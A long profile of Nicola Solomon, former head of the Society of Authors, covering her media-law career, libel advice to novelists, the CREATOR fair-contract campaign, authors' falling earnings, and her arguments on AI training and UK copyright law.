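# Nicola Solomon: from media lawyer to chief executive of the Society of Authors

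## Her legal career and appointment to the Society of Authors

Nicola Solomon is an English solicitor who led the Society of Authors (SoA), the UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, from March 2011 to April 2024. Before that, she spent about 25 years at a law firm, where she worked on intellectual property and media law and had the SoA as a client for most of that time. She has also sat as a part-time judge, and she received an OBE in the 2025 New Year Honours.

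A lawyer is a reasonable choice to run a writers' union. Most authors have no employer or salary. They have legal rights in what they write, and their contracts, usually on the publisher's terms, set how much of those rights they give up and for how much money. The SoA reads these contracts clause by clause for its members. In London Book Fair's *5 Minute Interview with Nicola Solomon*, Solomon was asked to describe her work in 20 words and listed advising authors on contracts first.

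### In practice

Solomon studied law at the University of Warwick, according to The Bookseller's *SoA chief Solomon to step down in April 2024*. She qualified as a solicitor in 1984. When she was appointed to the SoA, Krieger reported in *The Jewish Chronicle* that she had spent 25 years at the media firm Finers Stephens Innocent, which would mean she joined in about 1986. The firm took that name only after a merger in 1999, so she presumably started at one of the two firms that merged. Later profiles credit her with "over 30 years" in the field, which is correct only if it includes her time at the SoA.

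Krieger also wrote that Solomon had been the SoA's solicitor for more than 20 years and a member since 1993, so she was advising the organisation before she joined it. There is little public record of her cases, and two talks to writers, in 2008 and 2009, give the best account of her daily work.

Much of Solomon's legal work concerned copyright, the right to control copying and other uses of a work. In the UK, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and needs no registration. The law firm PAIL Solicitors explains that it belongs to the creator by default, unless the creator is an employee who made the work as part of the job. Copyright protects the way an author has written something rather than the facts it contains. Solomon made this point in 2008 at a debate on free speech and copyright held by English PEN, the writers' free-expression charity. *The Holy Blood and the Holy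 Grail*, a book of speculative history, had been the basis of a failed lawsuit over Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. She thought the claimants would have had a much stronger case if they had argued about style instead of facts.

Copyright can also restrict writers. Andrew Lycett, a biographer on the same panel, had asked Arthur Conan Doyle's estate for permission to use 150 quotations, and the estate refused about 40% of them. Solomon explained that if an author publishes without asking, the copyright holder normally charges the fee afterwards. If the infringement was "flagrant", the fee can almost double, and in the worst case the author may have to hand over every published copy. A lawyer for authors has to know both sides of this law, since clients often use material that belongs to other clients.

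Contract work determines who ends up holding the copyright. Under a licence, the author permits a use, such as a paperback edition, and keeps the copyright. Under an assignment, the author transfers the copyright. The difference tends to show only when a work succeeds. Andy Harrower of Directors UK, which represents film and television directors, told MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that directors typically assign their copyright when they sign on to a production, for nothing or for a single payment, before anyone can know what the programme will earn. Authors also have moral rights, which are personal to them and separate from the copyright. The main ones are the right to be named and the right to object to derogatory treatment of the work. UK law lets an author waive these rights, so a careful adviser checks the contract for a waiver.

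Libel and privacy law both concern the people an author writes about, and writers easily confuse them. Libel covers damaging statements that the writer cannot defend, usually because they are false, while privacy law can stop a writer from publishing something true. *Meeting on Privacy and Libel at the Society of Authors* (2009), one listener's notes on a talk by Solomon that year, records how quickly privacy law had grown. In 2002 the courts let a newspaper publish a story about a footballer's visit to a prostitute, but by 2008 Max Mosley, then head of world motorsport, had won a privacy case over coverage of his sex life. The model Naomi Campbell won her case because courts treat health as private, along with family life and the contents of a home. Courts weigh such privacy against the public's interest in the story. Solomon was uneasy about the law's direction, and at the English PEN debate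 she described a "culture where free speech is being undermined by people who can pay".

### A villain with a real person's name

Her fullest published advice on libel dates from 2015, when she was already running the SoA. In *Avoiding a legal bind*, an article for self-published authors, Norford (2015) asked her how a new writer can stay out of court. Solomon replied that libel has the same definition in fiction and non-fiction. She defined it as a published statement that makes people think worse of an identifiable living person and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation.

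Solomon warned that "it is possible to libel people accidentally". For example, if a novelist invents a dentist in Hull who robs his patients under anaesthetic, and a real dentist there has the same name, the novelist could libel him without ever having heard of him.

Readers must first be able to take the character for the real dentist, and here the name, trade and town all point to him. A name alone may not identify anyone, and in 2009 Solomon suggested using a very common one, such as John Smith, as one way to stay safe. Leaving the name out doesn't protect the writer if the description fits. She gave the example of a writer who says that one of the salespeople at a certain firm is dishonest, in which case every salesperson there might have a claim.

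The dentist must next show serious harm, a requirement Parliament added in the Defamation Act 2013. In 2009 Solomon had described an easier test for claimants, under which the words had to lower someone's reputation in the judgment of "right thinking people". The dentist might now be able to show serious harm if patients read the novel and moved to another practice, but a few jokes at the golf club would probably not be enough.

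Solomon believed that the disclaimer many novelists would rely on, which says that the characters bear no likeness to any real person, "will not stand up in a court of law". Libel depends on what readers understand and how that affects the claimant, and a patient who recognises the dentist in a novel will still recognise him after reading the disclaimer.

*Whose Name Anyway?* (2006) describes a similar case involving the crime novelist Jake Arnott, whose *Johnny Come Home* came out in April 2006 and was withdrawn from shops in August. The novel had a nasty character called Tony Rocco, a former big-band singer, who shared his name and profession with a real and entirely respectable man. ArtsJournal's *Steal A Name And Your Book May Be Pulped* drew the same lesson as Solomon, that neither a "purely coincidental" disclaimer nor ignorance of the real person protects an author. The case predates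 the serious-harm rule, but a performer whose living depends on his name might well satisfy it.

Solomon recommended checking a phone book or directory before settling on a character's name. In 2009 she had gone further, advising novelists to give a character an age, an occupation and an address, and then check that no such person lived there.

Non-fiction writers cannot rename their subjects, so they depend more on the defences. Solomon listed truth, honest opinion, public interest, and peer-reviewed statements in scientific or academic journals. These give little help to the novelist, who invented the dentist's crimes and so cannot prove them or present them as opinion. Truth is the obvious defence for a biographer or journalist, but the writer has to prove it. Solomon therefore advised writers to check facts carefully and note the source of each one.

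Even a good libel defence is expensive. Ian Bloom, the retired media solicitor whom Norford interviewed alongside Solomon, put specialist solicitors at £400 to £750 an hour and a contested action at hundreds of thousands of pounds. Damages matter less. Bloom described £200,000 as roughly the ceiling for the gravest libels; the notes from 2009 give it as the usual award, but the listener may have written down the maximum as the norm. Few authors could afford even a successful defence, and advice before publication is worth far more to them than a barrister afterwards.

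### General secretary, then chief executive

That sort of advice was a large part of what the SoA offered. Solomon had supplied it as an outside lawyer before she began running the organisation in 2011. She told Krieger that she had not been looking for another job but that this was "a dream one". She planned to use her legal experience to help members and to campaign on issues from library cuts to defamation law.

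Solomon succeeded Mark Le Fanu, who had been in post since at least 1991. According to Companies House, the official register of companies, Le Fanu resigned as the SoA's company secretary on 14 March 2011 and Solomon took over the same day. A British Copyright Council notice dates Le Fanu's retirement to the end of that month, so there was probably a short handover. Solomon left the role of company secretary on 19 April 2024, according to the register, after 13 years and about five weeks. The Bookseller's figure of 13 years is therefore closer than the 12 given by Anderson (2023) in *In England*.

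Solomon inherited the title of general secretary from Le Fanu. By November 2011 she was also using the title of chief executive, which appears in the British Copyright Council's *BCC representative to join the Patents County Court Users Committee*. The two titles overlapped for a while and appear to have referred to the same job. The Council's *New BCC Directors*, an undated notice from her early years in office, still uses "General Secretary". Later biographies, such as the University of Innsbruck's *Nicola Solomon*, backdate "Chief Executive" to March 2011.

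The SoA dates from 1884 and had just under 9,000 members when she took charge. It is both a company and a trade union. Its board, the management committee, consists of authors whom the members elect from among themselves, and the chief executive runs the staff. Members pay a subscription (around £90 a year in 2015) and get unlimited advice. The SoA also lobbies government, negotiates with publishers, and awards grants and prizes.

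The Society of Authors (SoA) will advise any member on a deal that someone else has found, but it does not publish books. A publisher acquires rights from an author, produces and sells the book, and pays the author a share, so their interests partly conflict. An agent is on the author's side but acts only for chosen clients, finds them deals and is paid by commission. A collecting society gathers money from uses too small or scattered for an author to license one by one, such as photocopying, and passes it on after deducting its costs. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that her society's deduction had fallen from 25% to 15% in a little over 20 years.

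The SoA resembles an agent in one respect. It manages the literary estates of dead authors, including George Bernard Shaw and Virginia Woolf, and the income helps pay for its other work. It therefore represents many biographers as well as some of the estates they have to ask for permission.

### Boards and the bench

Solomon's post led to roles in other organisations. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain, a separate union, nominated her to the board of the British Copyright Council, where organisations of copyright owners and performers work out common positions. ArtsProfessional reported that she later became the council's director for literary and dramatic works. By about 2017 she was also on the boards of the International Authors' Forum and the European Writers' Council, which bring together authors' organisations from different countries.

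She also chaired the Creators' Rights Alliance (CRA), a coalition of UK creators' organisations, and spoke for it before the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in September 2023. The CRA's members include the SoA, the National Union of Journalists (NUJ), the performers' union Equity and the Association of Photographers. The NUJ's London Freelance Branch describes them as representing people who "make our living from copyrighted works". By January 2025, when The Bookseller interviewed her for *Creators’ Rights Alliance chair says UK government has been beguiled*, she had handed over the chair and become a special adviser.

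One of Solomon's first jobs for the British Copyright Council was to draft its response to a plan for a small claims track at the Patents County Court. Without such a track, an illustrator with a few hundred pounds at stake had little reason to sue, because suing would cost more than they could recover. Lord Justice Jackson had recommended the track in a review of litigation costs in January 2010, and the government confirmed it the following year. In November 2011 the council's members voted unanimously to make Solomon their representative on the court's users' committee. The court has since become the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, part of the High Court. Its small claims track takes simple cases worth less than £10,000, most of which are now heard in Manchester.

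The track's judges are district judges and their part-time deputies. Solomon has been a deputy district judge since at least 2017, a post that can be held alongside a full-time job. New Law Journal's *B P Collins—Steven Smith* (2025) reports the appointment of another solicitor, who expected to sit for around 30 days a year.

In May 2026 she and a fellow deputy, Richard Vary, explained the small claims track to an online audience of more than 140. The barrister Jane Lambert attended, and her account in *IPCG Knowledge Share* (Lambert, 2026) records the advice that claimants should not start with Money Claim Online, the general service for debts, and should remember to pay the hearing fee, which some with promising claims had not done. Both judges warned against using AI to prepare a case. They described a claimant whose AI system had written the claim form and arguments and invented legal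 authorities. The judge dismissed the claim and ordered the claimant to pay extra costs.

Lambert asked why the track's judgments were not on BAILII, the free online law library. Solomon answered that they do not bind other courts. Lambert objected that BAILII carries the decisions of Nominet, the internet domain registry, "which is not even a court".

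## Fair pay and fair contracts for authors

Much of Solomon's campaigning was about bad contracts. A small claims court helps an author whose publisher has broken a contract, but does little if the contract itself is bad and the publisher has kept to it. From 2015 she argued that the law should set minimum terms for authors' contracts. She set out the argument in full on 19 September 2023, at the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's hearing on what creators earn.

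### The argument for minimum terms

Solomon's argument starts from unequal bargaining power. A creator is usually one person who badly wants the work, negotiating with a company that has lawyers and a standard contract. The law treats them as two businesses in a fair negotiating position, which she told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee was a fantasy. The Writing Platform's *The State of the Author* describes the same problem in publishing, where many contracts are take-it-or-leave-it and most authors can't afford a lawyer, although those with strong agents do better.

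She also told the MPs that creative work is "a winner takes all economy". She said people at the top now take more of the money, and mid-range writers, who used to do all right, take less. In the 2022 survey described below, the top tenth of authors earn about 47% of all the income, which supports her on inequality but doesn't show that contracts are the cause. Readers buy a few books in huge numbers, and even a very fair contract pays very little for a book that sells 600 copies.

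Caroline Norbury of Creative UK, an industry body, gave evidence alongside Solomon and named another cause of low pay, the ready supply of newcomers who will work for less. Solomon said companies underpay artists because they assume artists "would do this anyway". A large supply of willing writers helps the case for a legal minimum, because no author can hold out for better terms alone. But publishers might respond to a minimum by signing fewer books, which Solomon did not address at the hearing.

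She next said that the Unfair Contract Terms Act "does not apply to creators or to copyright". This overstates the exception, since the 1977 Act excludes a contract only so far as it creates or transfers a right in copyright. The Act is also mostly about clauses that limit a business's own liability, so ending the exception would not by itself shorten a publishing contract or raise a royalty. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a much broader fairness test, but it protects consumers, and an author selling rights in a book is not a consumer. Solomon wanted the law to consider the relative size of the two parties instead.

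Employees can bargain as a group, but competition law treats self-employed authors as separate businesses, which risk breaking the law if they agree prices with each other. Solomon said that unions therefore "often cannot negotiate for them". Some unions can, and the actor John Hollingworth told the same hearing about his PACT-Equity contract, which rests on a collective agreement between the actors' union and the producers' trade body. Authors in the US face the same difficulty, and the Authors Guild has drafted an exemption from antitrust law for freelance creators there.

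Solomon concluded that Parliament had to intervene. She said her terms were not radical, because responsible companies already accepted them, but there were "plenty of cowboys out there", and a voluntary code does not bind such companies. The Publishers Association has a voluntary code, which Solomon had called "excellent" in 2016 while asking publishers to honour it and update it for e-books.

### What authors earn

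The earnings figure that campaigners quote most is £7,000 a year. It comes from *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022), a survey by CREATe, the University of Glasgow's copyright research centre. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) paid for the survey but did not control the analysis.

The £7,000 is the median self-employed writing income, in the 2020/21 tax year, of authors who spend at least half their working time writing. Their median income from all sources, including other jobs, was £21,479. The group can include people who write for only half the week, so comparing the £7,000 with a full-time minimum wage needs some care.

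| Survey | Median as reported | In 2021 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | £12,330 | £17,608 |
| 2014 | £11,000 | £12,455 |
| 2018 | £10,497 | £11,329 |
| 2022 | £7,000 | £7,000 |

After inflation, median earnings fell by 38% between the last two surveys and by 60% over the whole period, but each survey had different respondents. In 2022 the researchers reached about 60,000 authors and got 2,759 responses, under 5%. Only 1,104 of those gave earnings for 2020/21, which was also a pandemic year. The researchers did not weight the answers to match the profession, because there is no settled count of who is an author. Authors with a grievance about money may be more likely to reply, or the busiest and best paid may skip surveys. I trust the direction of the trend, which four surveys share, more than the exact size of the last drop.

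Thomas and colleagues report that 19% of authors in this group earned all their income from writing, down from 28% in 2018 and 40% in 2006. Solomon, using the 2014 survey, put the share of UK authors living solely from writing at 11.5%. The figures probably differ because that survey counted a different group, which makes them harder to compare.

No newer median had replaced the £7,000 figure by late 2026. ALCS's *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments* (2026) still cites the 2022 research as its most recent. Wood's *When can writers quit their day job?* (2026) reports a newer finding that 86% of authors say generative AI has reduced their earnings, but that finding doesn't measure how much they earn.

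### The seven CREATOR terms

The SoA launched its CREATOR terms in July 2015. Solomon set them out in a guest article for BookMachine, *What are Words Worth?* (2016), and gave MPs much the same list seven years later.

C is for clarity. The contract must be in writing and state exactly which rights the author is granting, so a publisher that wants audio or translation rights has to name them. R is for remuneration, meaning fair payment for each use of the work, which the author cannot sign away. It includes a "bestseller clause". An illustrator paid £500 for a picture book that went on to sell a million copies would get a share of the success even if she had assigned her copyright. This term would change many contracts, as about a third of authors in the 2022 survey reported signing a buy-out, a single payment with no royalties.

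E stands for exploitation, or "use it or lose it". A publisher that takes audio rights but never makes an audiobook would have to give them up, and the author could offer them to someone else. A stands for accounting, which would require publishers to send clear, detailed statements. Without them, an author cannot tell whether a royalty is right or a bestseller clause has taken effect.

T is for terms, chiefly how long the contract lasts. The campaign asks for a reasonable length, with regular reviews and a right of reversion where appropriate, but does not specify a number of years. O is for ownership, a slightly misleading label because authors could still assign their copyright. The demand is for credit for every use and respect for the integrity of the work, and authors would not be able to waive their moral rights.

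The last R stands for reasonableness. Some clauses would be void automatically, and others would fail a general test if, contrary to good faith, they tilted the contract heavily against the author. The wording closely follows the Consumer Rights Act. The rules could apply to clauses that make the author cover all of the publisher's legal risk or stop the author from writing a competing book. Solomon complained about both kinds of clause in 2016.

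She told the committee that each of the terms was already law somewhere in the world. That is good evidence that the terms are workable, but weaker evidence that they raise authors' pay, since Thomas and colleagues cite research showing falling creative incomes in the EU as well as in Australia, Canada and the US.

The SoA also wanted authors to get at least half of e-book revenue instead of the usual 25%, though this was not one of the seven terms. Publishers defend the lower rate by arguing that a digital edition still needs editing, marketing and an advance. Solomon accepted that contracts were only one reason for falling earnings, but wrote that publishers' revenues had held steady and their profit margins had risen while authors' incomes fell. She also described publishers' early response to the campaign as positive.

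Other organisations did much of the work. The International Authors Forum's *Ten Principles for Fair Contracts for Authors* (2016) made similar demands, beginning with the principle that contracts should not last forever. The CRA turned the seven terms into a draft Private Member's Bill, described in London Freelance's *A campaign for fair contracts*, and hoped for a debate in Parliament. It later ran a separate campaign for prompt and professional payment, reported in The Bookseller's *Creative Rights Alliance launches Pay the Creator campaign*. Solomon launched the terms at the SoA and then argued for them in public for most of a decade.

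### Ten years of sales on a 110-year contract

Solomon told MPs that authors sign contracts for the life of copyright, although most books sell for no more than about ten years. Suppose a novelist signs such a contract at 40 and dies at 80. The publisher holds the rights for the remaining 40 years of her life and for 70 years after her death, 110 years in all. If the book sells for only the first ten years, neither she nor her heirs can move it to another publisher during the next century unless the contract lets them recover the rights.

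Many contracts have a clause that returns the rights to the author, traditionally when the book goes out of print. But an e-book costs almost nothing to keep on sale, so a publisher can say the book is still available even if it sells only three copies a year. For this reason, the International Authors Forum argued that "out of print" no longer works as a test.

Suppose the old novel could still bring in £1,000 a year as an e-book. At 25%, the author gets £250, and at the SoA's proposed rate she would get £500. If the rights came back to her and she published it herself, she could keep what was left of the £1,000 after the retailer's cut and her own costs. These sums are too small to live on, but the difference might matter to an author with ten old novels.

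The publisher also has a case for long contracts, which let it collect on the rare late success. It lost money on other books from the same year, and it can't predict which forgotten novel will become a television series in year 30. If contracts ended after ten years, some publishers would probably offer smaller advances. A use-it-or-lose-it rule seems a better compromise than a fixed limit, because a publisher still selling the book properly could keep the rights.

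### What EU authors got

The EU passed rules of this kind in 2019 with the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which was the first EU law to regulate creators' contracts, according to CREATe. It requires appropriate and proportionate pay when authors license or transfer their exclusive rights. Publishers must report to authors at least once a year on how they have used the work and what it has earned. If the original fee is disproportionately low compared with later revenue, the author can claim more. This is similar to Solomon's bestseller clause. Authors can also take back rights that a publisher is not using.

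Under the directive, our novelist would know what her book was earning and could rely on a legal right rather than the publisher's goodwill. But the directive would not settle her case completely. Member states can decide how long an author must wait before taking rights back, and a publisher might still argue that three e-book sales a year count as use. The directive also allows lump-sum payments in some cases.

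The SoA urged its members to support the directive in August 2018, as CREATe's *Society of Authors call for Copyright Directive support* (2018) records. It warned that if the EU rejected the law, Britain would probably leave before another one came along. The EU adopted the directive, but Britain left in January 2020, before the June 2021 deadline for putting it into national law, and the British government chose not to implement it.

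### Festivals, libraries and used books

Three of Solomon's other campaigns each targeted a single use of authors' work that earned them little or nothing. The Bookseller reported that the SoA credited her with all three when she announced her retirement.

The most public dispute was about literary festivals, many of which charged for tickets and paid the caterers but not the speakers. Festivals answered that authors gained publicity and sold books. At a typical paperback royalty of 7.5%, an author earns about 75p on a £9.99 book and would have to sell 200 copies at the signing table to match a modest fee of £150. Even then, the royalties might only go towards paying off her advance.

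In January 2016 Philip Pullman, then president of the SoA, resigned as patron of the Oxford Literary Festival because it did not pay its authors. He was also backing the contract campaign that month, and *Creator campaign for fair contracts* (2016) quotes him saying that creators are too often exploited. The festival promised to discuss fees after that year's event. Solomon's organisation had already been pressing festivals to pay, but Pullman's resignation got the attention. No law requires festivals to pay authors, and practice still varies.

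Public Lending Right (PLR) pays authors from public funds when libraries lend their books, but it did not cover e-books borrowed from home, which is how nearly everyone borrows them. The Digital Economy Act 2017 extended the scheme to these loans from 1 July 2018, and the first payments followed in early 2020. At 12p a loan, close to the rate in most recent years, an author whose e-books are borrowed 2,000 times in a year receives £240. The scheme pays each author at most £6,600 a year, equivalent to 55,000 loans at that rate.

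The change was fair, but it did not bring authors as a group much new money. The government divides a fixed fund by the number of loans, so counting e-book loans mostly moves money towards authors whose readers borrow e-books. ALCS and other bodies had also lobbied for the change.

AuthorShare, which started in 2021, pays authors when certain online booksellers sell second-hand copies of their books. The scheme is voluntary because copyright law gives authors no control over a copy once someone has bought it. The used-book dealers World of Books and Bookbarn International provided £200,000 for the first year, which ALCS was to distribute, with a limit of £1,000 per author. Split equally among 10,000 authors, that would be £20 each. The SoA's tribute credits Solomon with setting up the scheme. This seems generous, since the dealers supplied the money, ALCS supplied the payment system and William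 Pryor of Bookbarn had proposed the idea, though her organisation's support helped to make it respectable.

### A levy on phones

A much larger sum was at stake in the Smart Fund, a proposed levy on phones and other devices that people use to copy and store creative work. Manufacturers would pay a small part of each sale into the fund, and collecting societies would share it among creators. Supporters estimated that it would raise £250 million to £300 million a year and told the committee that 45 other countries had similar systems.

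Reema Selhi, of the visual artists' collecting society, made most of the case at the 2023 hearing. She said the campaign's own study of countries with levies had found no effect on device prices over ten years. Hollingworth, on the same panel, thought buyers would not mind paying an extra £2 or £3, which is reasonable but does not address whether levies raise prices. Selhi said the trade body techUK had not replied to the campaign. The campaign was never mainly Solomon's, but she supported the fund and wanted some of the money to pay for training and for help throughout creators' careers.

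### From commissioner to champions

The committee reported in April 2024, the month Solomon left the SoA. Its recommendations, summarised in the law firm Wiggin's *Creator Remuneration*, were about as good as she could have hoped for. The MPs called for a private copying levy and told the government to use the CREATOR campaign as a basis for fair working standards. They also wanted a freelancers' commissioner with "appropriate powers" across government departments, an idea ALCS had put forward and Solomon had backed at the hearing. Even *Public Affairs*, from the publishers' trade body PPA, listed the CREATOR recommendation among the measures to safeguard creators.

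A general election took place before the government replied. The new government's response, which WiredGov's *Creator remuneration* (2024) dates to 1 November 2024, did not commit to the levy. According to a second note from the same law firm, Wiggin's *Creator Remuneration*, ministers wanted more evidence that the levy would work and noted that people copy less now that they stream. That is a serious objection to a levy meant to pay for copying. On contracts, the government pointed to its Employment Rights Bill and wider plans for work, which offer little to a novelist who has no employer. It agreed to consider the case for a commissioner.

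Music creators got further than authors. The UK Government's *The government’s work on music streaming* lists official research from February 2023 on contract adjustment and rights reversion, and measures from July 2025 by record labels to raise creators' earnings. These measures came through a working group and involved no new law on contracts.

The commissioner became a "champion" in the government's plan for the creative industries in June 2025. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the champion would have enough power to make departments change anything (Parallel Parliament, *Creative Industries*, 2026). On 1 September the government appointed two freelancers, Leila D'Aronville and Lizzie Crump. The UK Government's *New ‘Freelance Champions’ to put creative workers at the heart* says they will represent 703,000 self-employed people.

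Their job description, DCMS's *Creative Freelance Champion*, answers the peer's question fairly clearly. It sets an 18-month term, a maximum of eight days a month and a £60,000 fee, with the days and fee split if two people share the role. The champions can speak for freelancers in government, collect evidence and work with others to improve contracts, but they cannot order a publisher to do anything. The NUJ, the journalists' union, has already asked them for a media industry meeting on freelance pay. Eleven years after the SoA launched the CREATOR terms, Parliament had not made them law.

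## Her position on AI and copyright

The CREATOR terms are meant for contracts between companies and authors, but most authors whose work was used to train generative AI were never offered a contract. Technology companies build these systems by copying enormous amounts of text, much of it in copyright, and adjusting a model until it predicts that text well. In 2022 the UK government proposed a text and data mining exception that would have let companies do this for any purpose without the copyright owner's permission. Ministers dropped the plan in early 2023 after the creative industries objected. In December 2024 a new government revived the proposal with an opt-out, which would let companies train on a work unless the rights holder had reserved it.

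### What she said, 2023 to 2025

AI came up again in the last few minutes of the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's hearing on 19 September 2023. The Labour MP Kevin Brennan read out a short manifesto and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Solomon did, and added that companies should pay for all uses, creators should be able to refuse, and developers should disclose what goes into their models and what comes out. She wanted the Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright, to state that unlicensed training is infringement, and Parliament to legislate if people still disagreed.

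Brennan then asked how a licence fee should be shared out, since nobody can easily trace an AI system's output back to particular authors. He suggested spending part of it on new talent. Solomon said this was the idea behind the Smart Fund, the proposed levy on devices. A collective payment like this is much easier to run than millions of separate licences, but it fits awkwardly with a right to refuse, because a levy usually pays creators for uses they cannot stop.

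When she announced her retirement the following month, many authors had just discovered that their books were in AI training data. Solomon told The Bookseller that creators needed payment for the use of their work, control over it and protection from fakes.

She turned to jobs in a November speech, covered in The Bookseller's *Solomon tells FutureBook writers can't afford for copywriting jobs to be lost*. Copywriting, research and editing support many writers until their books can, and she said authors could not afford to lose that work to machines. She quoted KPMG as estimating that 43% of writing jobs would be lost, but KPMG had made the weaker claim that AI could do 43% of writers' tasks. She was still right about where the damage would start. Two years later her successor, Anna Ganley, named copywriters, translators and scriptwriters as the worst affected, in the Communications and Digital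 Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025).

The SoA also lobbied as an organisation. In the Publishers Association's *Trade Bodies issue joint statement on Artificial Intelligence*, released for the AI Safety Summit that November, it joined three other book-trade bodies in asking the prime minister to protect human authorship. It also sent written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the AI systems that generate text. The SoA argued that AI systems would collapse without creators' work and that technology companies should therefore pay for it. Solomon was running the SoA at the time, but the evidence was the organisation's and not her personal statement.

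OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed that AI models depend on copyrighted material. It told the same inquiry that training leading models without it would be "impossible", according to Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse*. OpenAI used this to defend its practices, while the SoA thought it was a reason for developers to pay for the material. In early 2024 the Lords committee sided with authors and called on the government to settle the dispute "definitively", with legislation if necessary. The Publishers Association welcomed the call.

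The Society of Authors asked for payment for past infringement as well as future use in *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing* (2024), published shortly before Solomon left. The survey gives some idea of the harm but may overstate it, because members who had lost work to AI had more reason to reply.

By August 2024 Solomon was speaking only for the Creators' Rights Alliance, which accepted that AI programs could be useful but objected to companies training them on creators' work without authorisation. The New Publishing Standard, a publishing news site, quoted the coalition's refusal to give permission and called Solomon the Society of Authors' departed "Chief Luddite". The label doesn't fit her well, because she had told the FutureBook audience that authors were good at innovation and would adapt, and she wanted funding to train them in the new tools.

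Solomon explained her position most fully in a January 2025 interview with The Bookseller (2025), which she gave as the CRA's special adviser during the consultation on the opt-out. She said that officials had gathered creative organisations before the consultation to ask whether an opt-out would work, and all of them had said no. She blamed lobbying, saying that big technology companies have policy staff in Whitehall, which creators cannot afford.

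### Her argument

Companies copy protected works to train AI models. UK law already requires permission for copying, so Solomon saw no gap in the law, and she called the Copyright Act "a gold standard system that works". Authors can sell that permission through licensing, which she described as "absolutely the way forward", provided that creators enter into it freely.

An opt-out would make an author act to keep a right she already has. Solomon thought it would fail in practice because creators can't find out what a company has used and would struggle to enforce their rights if they could. She also warned publishers against selling rights they might not own, and said they should start by assuming they do not hold the AI rights in their authors' books.

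Some of these claims raise legal questions: whether unlicensed training breaks UK law, whether the proposed exception would breach an international treaty, and who holds the AI rights in a book. Others need empirical evidence about whether opt-outs work and whether ordinary creators can enforce their rights.

Solomon believes, on moral grounds, that a company should ask before using someone's work and pay for it. She compared the technology companies to burglars who say "we've forced our way into your house" and then tell the owner to stop moaning. A court could reject her reading of copyright law without refuting this moral claim. A minister could also agree that taking the books was unfair but still decide that cheaper AI was worth it.

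### Copying in Britain and copying abroad

The culture department responded to the interview by saying that the application of copyright law to AI was "disputed" and that uncertainty was holding back both sectors. But people can dispute a law that is fairly clear, and 14 months later the UK government described this one much as Solomon had. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepted that anyone who downloads protected works in the UK for AI training infringes copyright unless they have a licence or an exception applies.

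Two existing copyright exceptions might help an AI developer. One allows temporary copies, such as those a web browser makes to display a page, but only if they have no independent economic significance. The other allows data mining for non-commercial research. Neither looks broad enough to cover a company that assembles a huge dataset and sells access to the model.

The department's point about uncertainty has some support. The trade body techUK told the consultation that its smaller members had trouble getting large amounts of data, and life sciences companies reported similar problems. Yet the UK government conceded in 2026 that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affected AI development. The SoA, by then under Ganley, had told ministers that their proposals were creating uncertainty and hurting the market for licences.

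Solomon said that she had repeatedly asked technology companies in government meetings why training on pirated books was not infringement, and that they had never explained it to her. That may well be true of the meetings, but developers have publicly made several arguments about training in general. Google told the consultation that its models are "not databases" and store "learned relationships" between pieces of text. On this view, the finished model contains no copy of any novel.

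That is a serious argument about the model, but it does not excuse the copies a company makes earlier, when it downloads the novel and prepares it for training. Solomon had told the FutureBook audience that people should not humanise machines, and talk of "learning" illustrates the risk. A company usually has to copy a book to train a model on it, while a person can learn from a library book without doing so. Models also sometimes reproduce what they were trained on. The Publishers Association told the government about one that had produced verbatim text from a Harry Potter novel.

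The companies' better answer is that they do the copying outside the UK. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens normally applies. Large AI developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. There they rely on fair use, a defence that US courts decide case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

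More than 70 copyright cases involving AI have reportedly started in US courts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic, the AI company, later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Solomon's burglary comparison therefore holds up quite well for pirated books. Her claim that existing UK law covers AI training is right for training done in the UK but not for training done in California, and she did not address this in the interview.

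### The Berne Convention

Solomon also said that the opt-out proposal went against the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on authors' rights. She did not name an article, but at least two rules in the treaty support her argument. One stops countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration, and requiring an author to file an opt-out to keep control of her book looks rather like a formality.

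The other is the "three-step test" for exceptions. A country may allow copying without permission only in certain special cases, and the copying must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. All commercial AI training is hard to describe as a special case. And now that publishers sell training licences, training without a licence competes with one of the normal ways of making money from a book.

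However, EU countries, Japan and Singapore are bound by the same test, and all have data mining exceptions that can cover commercial AI training. These exceptions have limits, such as Japan's exclusion of uses that unreasonably prejudice rights holders. No international tribunal has ruled against any of them, so Solomon had a respectable argument about the treaty but could not point to an established breach. The argument would also have been of limited use to an individual author, because British courts apply an Act of Parliament even where it conflicts with a treaty.

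### Why an opt-out is hard to use

A novelist who wants to keep her books out of AI training can use a robots.txt file on her website to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. The file doesn't apply to an extract on a bookseller's site or a pirated copy of the whole novel on a server abroad. She also can't tell whether a company collected the book before she added the file. Photographers have the same problem on a larger scale. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers told the Communications and Digital Committee that her members' archives averaged around 440,000 images.

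In March 2026, the Lords committee reached much the same conclusion as Solomon. The Freelance's *Lords demand respect for copyright* reports that the committee found the tools for reserving rights "fragmented, poorly understood" and an unreasonable burden on individuals. The committee also cited studies suggesting that most crawlers run by large companies respect robots.txt, although some ignore it or disguise themselves. Solomon's burglary comparison implies worse behaviour than this, but a single crawler that ignores robots.txt can put a book into a dataset that other companies then use.

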